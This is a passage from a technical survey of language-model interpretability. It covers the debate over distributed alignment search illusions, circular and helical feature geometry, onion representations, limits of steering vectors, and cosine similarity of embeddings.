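Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the network's third neuron, the genuine pathway, fails the same test. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), which for the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

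That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 and the whole effect remains. But the same is true of the illusory direction v, because what is left of it also lies along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine pathway does. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish v from the genuine pathway in this network, because the output depends on only one direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions.

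Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction with a disconnected part is not suspicious, because inputs make the neurons vary in some directions, later weights read others, and there is no reason to expect the two sets to match. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the small network. Rotating its hidden layer makes v the faithful direction, so the labels there are artificial. They reply that in a real model, the equivalent rotation would have to mix components that appear to do different jobs, such as attention heads and MLP layers.

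A second disagreement is about measurement. Wu and colleagues take a change in only 4.2% of the answers to mean that DAS found nothing, since the model gets 91.6% right. They note that the logit difference can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for instance if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues counter that several components usually share a task, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

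Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions for facts, such as one that makes GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Here Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger. Each direction came from training on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the source's answer. DAS should train on many pairs and be tested on others. (The experiment on names did use new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.)

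The two groups hardly disagree about the results. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the names task themselves, they got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Neither group thinks the MLP direction is evidence that the layer tracks the order of the names.

### When a part does more than the whole

Swapping the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while swapping the whole residual stream lowered it by 123.6%, even though the residual stream contains that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this is common and explain when it happens.

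Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two embeddings, and let g be the gradient of the output, which gives the change in output per small step along each coordinate. To first order (ignoring curvature), swapping the whole embedding changes the output by g·Δ, and swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (g·d)(d·Δ). Summing (g·d)(d·Δ) over a full set of orthogonal directions gives g·Δ, so the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. The effect of one part exceeds that of the whole exactly when the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

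For example, let g = (2, −1) and Δ = (1, 1). Swapping the whole embedding changes the output by 2 − 1 = 1. Swapping only the first coordinate changes it by 2, because it omits the second coordinate's effect of −1. The first coordinate doesn't represent the facet more cleanly than the whole embedding does.

The largest effect of any single direction is

½(g·Δ + ‖g‖‖Δ‖),

which is about 2.08 in this example. The best direction lies halfway between g and Δ, so it is usually neither the direction in which the embedding changes nor the one that the output reads. If all pairs share the same g and their average change is at an angle θ to it, the largest effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the whole. In the tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

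How close a method gets to this maximum depends on its training objective. Standard DAS minimizes cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling until the expected answer has a probability of 1, even if the model is less certain when it reads the source text. Training therefore favors subspaces that have a larger effect on the output when patched than the whole vector does.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last embedding before the output, where swapping the whole embedding has exactly the same effect, T, as replacing the input text. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, swapping along some single direction had an effect clearly larger than T. Swapping along the direction found by DAS with the cross-entropy loss had an effect larger than T in 1,096 of these combinations. The median effect for DAS ranged from 1.64T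 to 3.00T across models.

They then changed only the training objective. When the loss was the squared difference from T for each pair, DAS started from the same initial directions but ended up a median of 3.0% away from T. With the cross-entropy loss, DAS exceeded T even on held-out prompts for RAVEL's attributes, in 223 of the 224 combinations where some direction could exceed it.

Perhaps the whole embedding has a smaller effect because it includes a second feature that works against the first. In one set of grammar tasks, for instance, the subject changes from one noun to another as well as from singular to plural. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only grammatical number, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations, with median effects of 1.20T to 2.14T.

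Earlier in the network, the whole embedding at one token usually carries only part of T, so the effect of swapping the DAS direction has to be compared with the effect of swapping the whole embedding at the same location. In the six smallest models, the DAS effect was larger at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. For example, in a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole embedding at the word "cherished" in layer 10 changed the model's verdict on the film by about 0.1T, while swapping the DAS direction changed it by 0.86T.

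Much of this excess comes from attention. Intervening along a learned direction can make later tokens attend more to the altered location than swapping the whole embedding would. Holding all attention weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only about 10% of the total effect of the whole-embedding swaps. For "cherished", holding them fixed reduced the effect of the DAS direction from 0.86T to 0.09T.

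The excess again depended on the objective. There was still an excess when the target was T, because a single location rarely carries all of T. Most of it disappeared when the target was the effect of swapping the whole embedding at the same location.

### Checking a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect e of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect G* of swapping the whole embedding at the same location, with a confidence interval. Since a location may matter only in combination with another, G* is the larger of two numbers, the effect of swapping it alone and the effect it adds when swapped together with one other part of the sentence.
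2. Report e/G*. If this is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
3. If G* is not clearly above 0 but e is, don't conclude that the network uses the location.

In every case, they also repeat the swap with attention held fixed. For "cherished", e/G* is 8.5. In the six smallest models, 4,300 locations met the condition in the third step and had a DAS effect clearly above G*. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04T. The whole check takes at most five extra model runs per pair and no further training.

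The check matters for ranking methods. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, scores methods by how far they shift the log-odds. An error in its released code affects 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS scored higher than swapping the whole embedding in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. Such a ranking favors DAS because it is the only method trained to produce a large effect. Measuring accuracy can hide the problem, because further shifts in the log-odds don't change accuracy once every answer is right.

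A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that a direction is the right one, though. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as swapping all three neurons, so it would pass the check. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small, which has much better support, has a ratio of about 1.14. The check measures how much of an effect the network itself produces at a location. Finding which direction carries that effect takes other evidence, such as which components write to the direction or read from it.

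### Why flexible maps make the test too easy

DAS can find only linear subspaces. If a model stores a facet non-linearly, the search could use curved ones instead. To do this, we pass the embedding through an invertible non-linear map φ, replace some of the resulting coordinates with the source's, and apply the inverse of φ to return to the embedding space.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on φ, such a test can succeed for any algorithm and any network that solves the task. Success without a limit on φ therefore doesn't show how the network solves the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always have different embeddings and that, at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some embedding. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from its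 embedding, stores whatever value the algorithm requires in the chosen coordinates, and after the swap returns an embedding that leads to the required output.

Their experiments show that ordinary training can find such maps. For the task with the two names, they tried to match Pythia language models of up to 410 million parameters to an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a non-linear map, the interchange accuracy was 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked clearly worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network computed the comparison. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared.

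The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the names task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout, even before training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This is a good practical reason to restrict the search to linear maps, because a test that an untrained network also passes can't be evidence about a trained one.

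Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they had partly learned the task too. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results show that even a single direction can produce an effect far larger than the network's own. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that the better behaviour of linear maps supports the linear representation hypothesis. They advise using linear maps if there is independent reason to think that the facet is linear, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map.

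Two controls help with either kind of map. The first repeats the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. The second tests the map on values that were absent from its training data, which is stricter than testing on new combinations of familiar values. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the accuracy of their non-linear map fell sharply. For tone, one could train the map on texts about law and sport and test it on texts about cooking.

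If a linear search finds no subspace that passes these tests, the model may not use the facet at that layer, or it may use it in a form that no linear subspace captures. A more flexible map can't distinguish these cases, because it might succeed in both.

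## Testing whether a facet is one-dimensional, additive and proportional

A subspace can pass every test so far and still not behave as its users expect. Someone who steers a model by adding a tone vector assumes that tone has a single direction, that the same vector works for every topic, and that doubling the vector doubles the change in formality. The last two assumptions are Olah's requirements of addition and scaling. Each of the three can fail separately.

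Testing them takes more than the two tones of the four texts. Suppose we also collect neutral texts (t = 0) and very formal ones (t = 2) on both topics, and let x(s, t) be the average embedding of the texts with topic s and tone t. Two differences then test the assumptions directly:

- *Additivity:* x(law, 1) − x(law, −1) − x(sport, 1) + x(sport, −1) is zero if the step from casual to formal is the same for both topics.
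- *Proportionality:* x(s, 2) − 2x(s, 1) + x(s, 0) is zero if the step from neutral to formal equals the step from formal to very formal.

In the altered example, where the formal sport text is at (−5, 1) instead of (−3, 1), the first difference is (2, 0). This is a large violation, because the difference is the same length as the step from casual to formal law. With real texts neither difference will be exactly zero, and the natural comparison is with how much the averages vary between random halves of the data.

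Proportionality can fail for a harmless reason. If the second difference points along the tone direction, the steps between averages are parallel but unequal, perhaps because the labels are unevenly spaced. A rater's "very formal" may not be exactly twice as far from neutral as "formal", and renumbering the labels would then fix the problem. But if the second difference has a component perpendicular to the tone direction, the averages lie on a curve, and renumbering the labels won't put them on a straight line.

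### Facets that need several dimensions

The days of the week are the best-known case of a bent path. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that they lie on a circle, and also defines when several dimensions make up one facet instead of several facets side by side. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature *reducible* if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two sets, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

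- The two sets are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The feature is a *mixture*, meaning that for some share of the inputs b is always 0, and those inputs don't overlap with the rest. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction, because a text about a poodle would have nothing along the direction for beagles.

If no rotation and shift achieves this, the feature is *irreducible*.

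Real embeddings never meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and it is 0 if the two can be made independent. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points f, over all choices of a vector v and an offset c, for which

|v·f + c| < ε √(average of (v·f + c)²),

with ε = 0.1 in their tests. It measures how many points fit into one thin slice of the space. Seven dog breeds with seven orthogonal directions score at least 6/7, or 86%, because six of them have a dot product of 0 with the direction of the seventh. Seven days evenly spaced on a circle score 2/7, or 29%, because a straight line passes through at most two of them. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

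To search for irreducible features in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity, rebuilt the embeddings from one group at a time, and scored the resulting clouds of points. Among 1,000 groups, those for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and the points in each formed a circle in calendar order. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, and they don't know why they found so few others with a clear meaning. So the scores can confirm a suspected circle, but they are weaker evidence that irreducible features are common.

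Ordinary probes can easily miss a circular arrangement. If the days of the week lie in order around a circle of radius 1, spaced 51.4° apart, the dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day. A linear probe for "is it Monday?" therefore works perfectly, as do similar probes for the other six days. Someone who ran only these probes would report seven separate linear features.

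The problem appears when we steer by adding a fixed vector. If we take the step from Monday to Tuesday and add it to Friday, the result is at an angle of 165°. The nearest day is Thursday, at 154°, so the same vector moves Friday back a day. Rotating the plane by 51.4° would move every day forward by one. Rotation is also a linear map, but it doesn't add the same vector to every day.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama answered 29. On months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the embedding at the day's token onto a circle. They then moved the embedding to another day's position on that circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost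 as much as replacing the whole embedding did. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the angle largely determined the answer. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, about what guessing would give.

The weekday circle therefore shows that not every facet has one direction, and that no single vector can be added to move every day to the next. It is still consistent with the decomposability assumption, because a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues agree, and call their features non-linear only in the sense that they need more than one dimension. They also found that the circle usually appears in the second and third principal components, while the first measures intensity and sets the circle's radius. The full shape is then closer to a cone, which fits Olah's picture of a circle made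 of rays.

### A shape that the model does not compute with

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Sheridan Feucht, Tal Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to work out dates, rather than rotating around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for any two numbers, and later layers convert 14 to February. With rotation, a model would find the day three days after Friday by starting at Friday and turning three sevenths of a circle. Small transformers trained only on arithmetic that wraps around do compute with circles.

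They first located the calculation with distributed alignment search. At the last token of the question, the input month and the number of months to add can each be swapped with over 95% accuracy just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after it, the accuracy for the input month falls by about 80 percentage points, and the answer can be swapped instead. Weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain addition gave a similar pattern at the same layer. Probes for the circle of months or weekdays succeed at the token that names the month or day, but at the last token they don't succeed reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the model has combined its inputs.

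Swapping the relevant subspace between tasks gave the most direct evidence. When the researchers copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap. The researchers also copied the subspace from "six months after August" into an addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 (such as 114), and it never answered with a month.

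These swaps also distinguish sums that lead to the same month. Both 3 and 15 correspond to March, but after the swap the model gives different numbers for them, so "answer month" would be the wrong label for the subspace. The months task alone could not show this, because swapping the subspace changed the answer as predicted nearly every time. Only a task in which "March" and "15" lead to different outputs could. In 63% of the months questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the swap still revealed the right sum, so those errors came from converting the sum to a month.

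The sum has its own circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 stores the sum's last digit, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position on it, and the circle with period 2 stores whether the sum is odd or even. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues trained linear probes for these circles on plain addition, then used the probes to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This worked only after they made the circles' radii ten times as large as normal, so other parts of the embedding probably carry some of the same information.

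In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. The researchers selected them because their output vectors lie largely in the subspace for the sum. Setting the 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero left it at 86%. All the neurons that met the same criterion for months and weekdays were among the 28, as were all but one of those for hours. Each neuron's response repeats with one of the six periods, and the neuron writes to the circle with that period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and without these two the model's predictions spread to neighbouring numbers.

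The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the token that names the day, and they found that information about the day moves from there to the last token around layers 15 to 17, before the calculation happens. A circle can therefore affect the answer by storing which day the question mentions, even if the model never rotates it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* covers one model and only questions that require adding, so other models may well use the circle differently.

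This gives us reason to doubt that a shape seen in a plot shows what the model computes. It isn't evidence against linear subspaces, which the researchers relied on throughout.

The shape can also affect accuracy without being enough to guarantee correct answers. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the months task to sums of up to 96, on which Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on sums of up to 24 raised this to 71.9%. It also made the circles with periods that fit base 10 more regular, while other periods changed little. They then fine-tuned the model only to move its embeddings towards ideal circles for the two inputs, without scoring its answers, and accuracy rose to 73.3%.

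The tidier circles seem to explain little of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues replaced those 14 dimensions in the original model with their values from the fine-tuned model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and replacing a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. Swapping the 16 directions in which the two models' embeddings differed most recovered most of the gain. Training towards the ideal shape evidently changed something else that the later layers use.

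### Curves that bend through many dimensions

A quantity such as length or formality might seem the most likely kind of facet to be represented by a single direction, with larger amounts further along it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines one such quantity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the number of characters so far in a line of text. The model needs this count to predict where a line of limited width will end. If a 50-character line already has 42 characters, there is room for a space and "tin" but not for a space and "aluminum". The model receives text as tokens rather than characters, so it has to keep track of the character count itself.

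A linear probe after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance (R²) in the number of characters since the last line break. But the average embeddings for each count from 1 to 150 don't lie on a straight line. It takes six principal components to capture 95% of their variance, and they form a twisting curve in these six dimensions that looks like a helix in the first three.

Both findings can be true because a curve can advance steadily in one direction while it swings back and forth in others, like a spiral staircase. Regression needs only the steady direction to predict the count, and its accuracy doesn't show whether the representation also bends. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about 5 characters. Gurnee and colleagues' classifier, which had a separate output for each of the 150 counts and so could follow the bends, also had a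 typical error of 5 characters.

The curve affects the model's behaviour. Deleting its subspace made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In a more precise test, the researchers subtracted the average embedding for the true count and added the average for a different count, restricting the change to the six dimensions. This changed whether the model broke the line. The edit uses the same averages whatever the text is about, so its success suggests that the count is roughly additive with the rest of the embedding.

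One advantage of a curve over a line here is that it can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors have similar lengths. Fitting 150 distinguishable positions on a line requires either very long vectors or very small gaps, and a transformer repeatedly rescales its vectors to similar lengths, which squeezes the far end of the line together.

The second is that a curve makes it possible to compare two numbers with a dot product. The model has to notice when the current count i comes close to the line width k. If both are single numbers along a line, their dot product is proportional to i·k, which keeps growing with i and never marks the end of the line. Suppose instead that they are at angles ωi and ωk on a circle, and an attention head first turns the count by a further ωm. The dot product is then

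cos(ω(k − i − m)),

which peaks when exactly m characters remain. This is a simplified version of what Gurnee and colleagues found. The vectors for counts and for line widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but after multiplication by the head's query and key matrices they line up almost perfectly, at a small offset. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so several heads with different offsets work together.

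The bending also makes the cosine between two count vectors change sign more than once as the counts get further apart. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts have negative cosines, and those for still more distant counts have positive cosines again. Gurnee and colleagues show that squeezing many ordered points into a few dimensions while keeping only close neighbours similar always produces such ripples. A positive cosine between the vectors for two distant counts therefore doesn't mean that the model treats those counts as alike.

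About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces with only slight curvature. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the next word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, a classifier based on three dimensions ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time. A facet can be strongly curved in an early layer and close to linear in a late one, so a test at one layer doesn't show whether the facet is linear at another.

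The character count violates the scaling requirement, so adding a fixed vector can't mean "ten more characters" everywhere on the curve. The assumption that the facet has its own linear subspace still holds, although the subspace needs six dimensions to represent a single number. Todd and colleagues found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B. Training the model towards an ideal helix reduced its average error in placing line breaks from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6.

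### When length carries identity

In all the cases so far, some fixed subspace holds the facet. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a code for which no such subspace exists. The researchers trained gated recurrent networks, whose memory is a single vector, to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Networks with 48 to 1,024 dimensions all learned to repeat at least 95% of the sequences without error.

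The facets here are the first token, the second token and so on. The largest networks gave each position its own subspace, while the smallest used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred and encoded its position in the vector's length. Csordás and colleagues call this second scheme an *onion representation*, because you have to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

To see how it works, let the token A be (1, 0) and the token B be (0, 1), and scale the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A B A becomes

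(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

Each coordinate works like a decimal number, with a 1 in every place where its token occurs. To output the sequence, the network finds the token with the largest contribution, subtracts that contribution, and repeats with the remainder.

A linear probe can't decode the second token. If we leave out the third token and order the sequences by their first coordinate, B B is at 0, B A at 0.1, A B at 1 and A A at 1.1. The second token alternates between B and A, so no threshold separates the two. Swapping the first coordinate between two sequences doesn't change the second token alone, because it changes all positions at once. But we can change the second token of A B A by adding 0.1(A − B), which gives (1.11, 0), the code for A A A.

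Csordás and colleagues compared this kind of scaled edit with two kinds of subspace swap. For the scaled edits, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. For the swaps, they used a version of distributed alignment search that also learned how many dimensions to give each position. They searched for a subspace for each token in one kind of swap, and for each pair of neighbouring tokens in the other.

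| Dimensions of the network | Swap, single tokens | Swap, pairs of tokens | Scaled edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the smallest networks, the subspaces fail almost completely. The search method did find subspaces in equally small networks that didn't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, so it isn't the cause of the failure. The edit also depends on learning how the scales decay with position. When the researchers fixed the scales instead, the edit's accuracy in the 64-dimensional networks fell to 21%. Even a non-linear probe failed when it had to read the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed one token at a time was almost always right.

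The evidence for an onion representation is that scaled edits work while swaps fail. The edits' success alone isn't evidence, because they also work in the largest networks, which have a subspace for each position.

The onion code is still a sum of vectors, so it satisfies addition. But it doesn't give each facet its own subspace, and length doesn't measure intensity, since a vector ten times as long means that A came one place earlier. The network plausibly uses this code because it needs only 30 directions, while separate directions for every token in every position would require about 300 in a space of 64 dimensions. Language models also have far more features than dimensions, so Csordás and colleagues think something similar could arise there, but they didn't test any language models. The code also suits only information that a network reads out in a fixed order, unlike a text's topic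 or tone.

### One vector with four effects

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, looked for failures of scaling and addition in commonly studied language models and steering tasks. If scaling holds, adding the same steering vector at greater strength should produce more of the same effect.

Hewitt trained a single vector v together with four strengths so that each strength steered the model towards only one of four tasks, a different one each time. One task was to write responses with negative sentiment. A researcher who tested only that strength would wrongly call v a sentiment direction, because v steered towards other tasks at the other strengths. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, while their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. If the effects were additive, the sum would have combined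 them.

One can object that these vectors may not correspond to any feature the model uses, because they were optimised by gradient descent to have exactly this strange behaviour. A difference between the average embeddings of two classes, or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, might behave less strangely.

Hewitt sees no reason to regard averaged vectors as more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. Averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and the trained vectors usually steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may really behave linearly, but concludes that linearity is too unreliable to assume without testing each intervention.

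The objection is strongest when these results are used as evidence about ordinary text. A vector with thousands of adjustable coordinates can satisfy many constraints at once, and the experiments show that such vectors exist, but not how often a model's own features behave this way. It would help to know whether embeddings of ordinary texts ever come close to the points that the four strengths produce. The results are better evidence about steering, because people who steer models often train their vectors in much the same way. They show that the later layers can respond to one direction in four different ways, so a good result at one strength doesn't guarantee a good result at another.

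Ordinary steering vectors are also unreliable, though less severely. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector was the average of the differences between paired embeddings. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences in the training data pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes in that data were well separated along the line between their averages.

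Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. The differences could also disagree because of noise, or because other facets change within the pairs, and the two measurements can't distinguish these causes. They are still useful as warnings because they require no steering. Braun also found that seven phrasings of the training prompts gave vectors with different directions but similar performance, which is another reason not to speak of *the* direction for a behaviour.

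Adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of an embedding, so a test of scaling should separate the two effects. Some recent methods rotate embeddings towards the steering vector without changing their length, and they outperform plain addition on several benchmarks. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* argues that this work did not sufficiently examine whether keeping the length fixed explains the improvement, and proposes a framework in which length and angle can vary independently.

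### Tests and the signature of each failure

For tone, the first three tests need at least three levels of formality on at least two topics.

| Possible failure | Test | Signature | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facet needs several dimensions | Average the embeddings for each value and count the principal components | Two or more large components. On a circle, the steps turn by a constant angle and lead back to the start | One direction per facet. A linear subspace can still hold it |
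| The path bends | Compare successive steps between the averages, as well as the fit of a linear probe | The probe fits almost perfectly, but the steps point in different directions | Scaling, and steering with one fixed vector |
| The facet's part depends on another facet | Compare the same step across topics | The difference between the steps is larger than the noise | The decomposability assumption itself |
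| The model computes with something else | Swap the subspace into a task where the rival labels predict different answers | The answer follows the other label, such as 14 instead of February | The facet's name, and any mechanism inferred from its shape |
| Length carries identity | Try subspace swaps of all sizes, then edits with a learned scale for each position | Every swap fails, but the scaled edits work | A separate subspace for each facet |
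| Later layers respond non-linearly | Vary the strength of a steering vector, and add vectors in pairs | New effects appear at some strengths, or only in the sum | Predicting one intervention from another |

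## Comparing two texts: overall similarity and similarity in one facet

Search, clustering and duplicate detection usually compare texts by the cosine similarity of their whole embeddings. If an embedding is a sum of parts that represent different facets of the text, the cosine mixes similarity in all the facets, and larger parts affect it more.

### Cosine as a weighted average

Suppose the parts of two embeddings x and y lie in the same orthogonal subspaces, and count the remainder as one of the parts. Since the dot product of x and y is then the sum over their parts, dividing by the lengths gives

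cos(x, y) = Σᵢ αᵢ cos(xᵢ, yᵢ), with αᵢ = ‖xᵢ‖‖yᵢ‖ / (‖x‖‖y‖).

The overall cosine is therefore an average of the cosines for the separate facets, weighted by the size of each part. (The weights add up to 1 if the parts have the same proportions in both texts, and to less than 1 otherwise.) In the version of the four texts with topic and tone at right angles, the topic part is three times as long as the tone part, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The formal law text compares with the other three as follows:

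| Compared with | Whole embedding | Topic part | Tone part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, casual | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| Sport, formal | −0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| Sport, casual | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first overall score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Topic determines the sign of every overall score, so someone using these scores to find texts with the same tone would get the casual law text first.

*StyleDistance* (2024) uses a test with this design, called STEL-or-Content. An embedding model has to pick which of two sentences matches the style of a third. The wrong choice is a paraphrase of the third sentence in a different style. Only models trained specifically to ignore content represented style more strongly than content.

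If the subspaces are not orthogonal, the sum also contains products of one facet's part with another's, and the similarity within a facet depends on the method of projection. When the tone direction is at 60° to the topic direction, orthogonal projection puts both law texts on the formal side of the tone line and both sport texts on the casual side, so the cosine within that line is 1 for the two law texts and −1 for the two formal texts. Oblique projection gives the correct values, −1 for the law texts and 1 for the formal texts.

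When a facet's subspace is a single line, the cosine between two texts can only be 1 or −1, so a slightly formal text and a very formal one get a cosine of 1, as if they were identical. For a facet that comes in degrees, the difference between the texts' positions on the line is a better measure.

### A few very large coordinates

The same formula applies if we treat every coordinate as a separate part. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used it to find out which coordinates determine the cosine between randomly chosen tokens in GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and one other language model. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's last layer, the coordinate that contributed most had an average value of 180, while the others were close to 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

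Such a coordinate can distort the scores in two ways. If it has nearly the same value for every text, it pushes all the scores towards 1. For example, adding a shared component of length 10 to the four texts, at right angles to both topic and tone, changes the scores of 0.8, −0.8 and −1 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.82. The embeddings now lie in a narrow cone. The scores keep the same order, but the sport texts now look similar to the law text.

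If the large coordinate also varies from text to text, it changes how pairs of texts rank by cosine similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the cosines computed from the remaining 767 explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original cosines. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero hardly changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2. These coordinates often responded to full stops or to the first position in the text.

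Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, was the remedy that worked best. It brought the cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity in nearly every layer. But it also changes the weights of the facets. In the four texts, standardising makes topic and tone equally large, so the formal law text has a cosine of 0 with both the casual law text and the formal sport text. These values are more correct than the earlier 0.8 and −0.8 only if there is a reason to count the two facets equally.

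### When another measure does better

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested how often this problem matters in practice by comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 embedding models and seven collections of sentence pairs. Parupudi scored each measure by its rank correlation with the collections' labels, and called a model "crowded" if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance and "well spread" otherwise.

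| | Ten well-spread models | Nine crowded models |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with cosine | 0.602 | 0.324 |
| Average gain from the best alternative | 0.001 | 0.055 |
| Change in cosine's correlation after removing the ten largest directions | −0.014 | +0.093 |

The best alternatives were measures that a few large values can't dominate. One replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, so a value of 180 counts only as the largest. This measure alone gained 0.053, so the advantage doesn't come from picking the best of 18 alternatives for each case. GPT-2 was the most extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

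Removing ten random directions from the crowded models had little effect on the alternatives' advantage, which suggests that the largest directions cause the problem. In the well-spread models, the largest directions carry useful information, so removing them makes cosine slightly worse.

Most models trained for text comparison were well spread and most plain language models were crowded, but each group had an exception, so measuring the variance of the coordinates is safer than relying on how a model was trained. Choosing a different model helps much more than choosing a different measure, since the crowded models stayed far below the well-spread ones even with the best alternative measure. A rank measure is also still an overall score that mixes the facets.

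### When training does not determine the cosine

Cosine similarity can also be meaningless when no coordinate is unusually large. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a simple kind of recommender system that learns a vector for each user and each item and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

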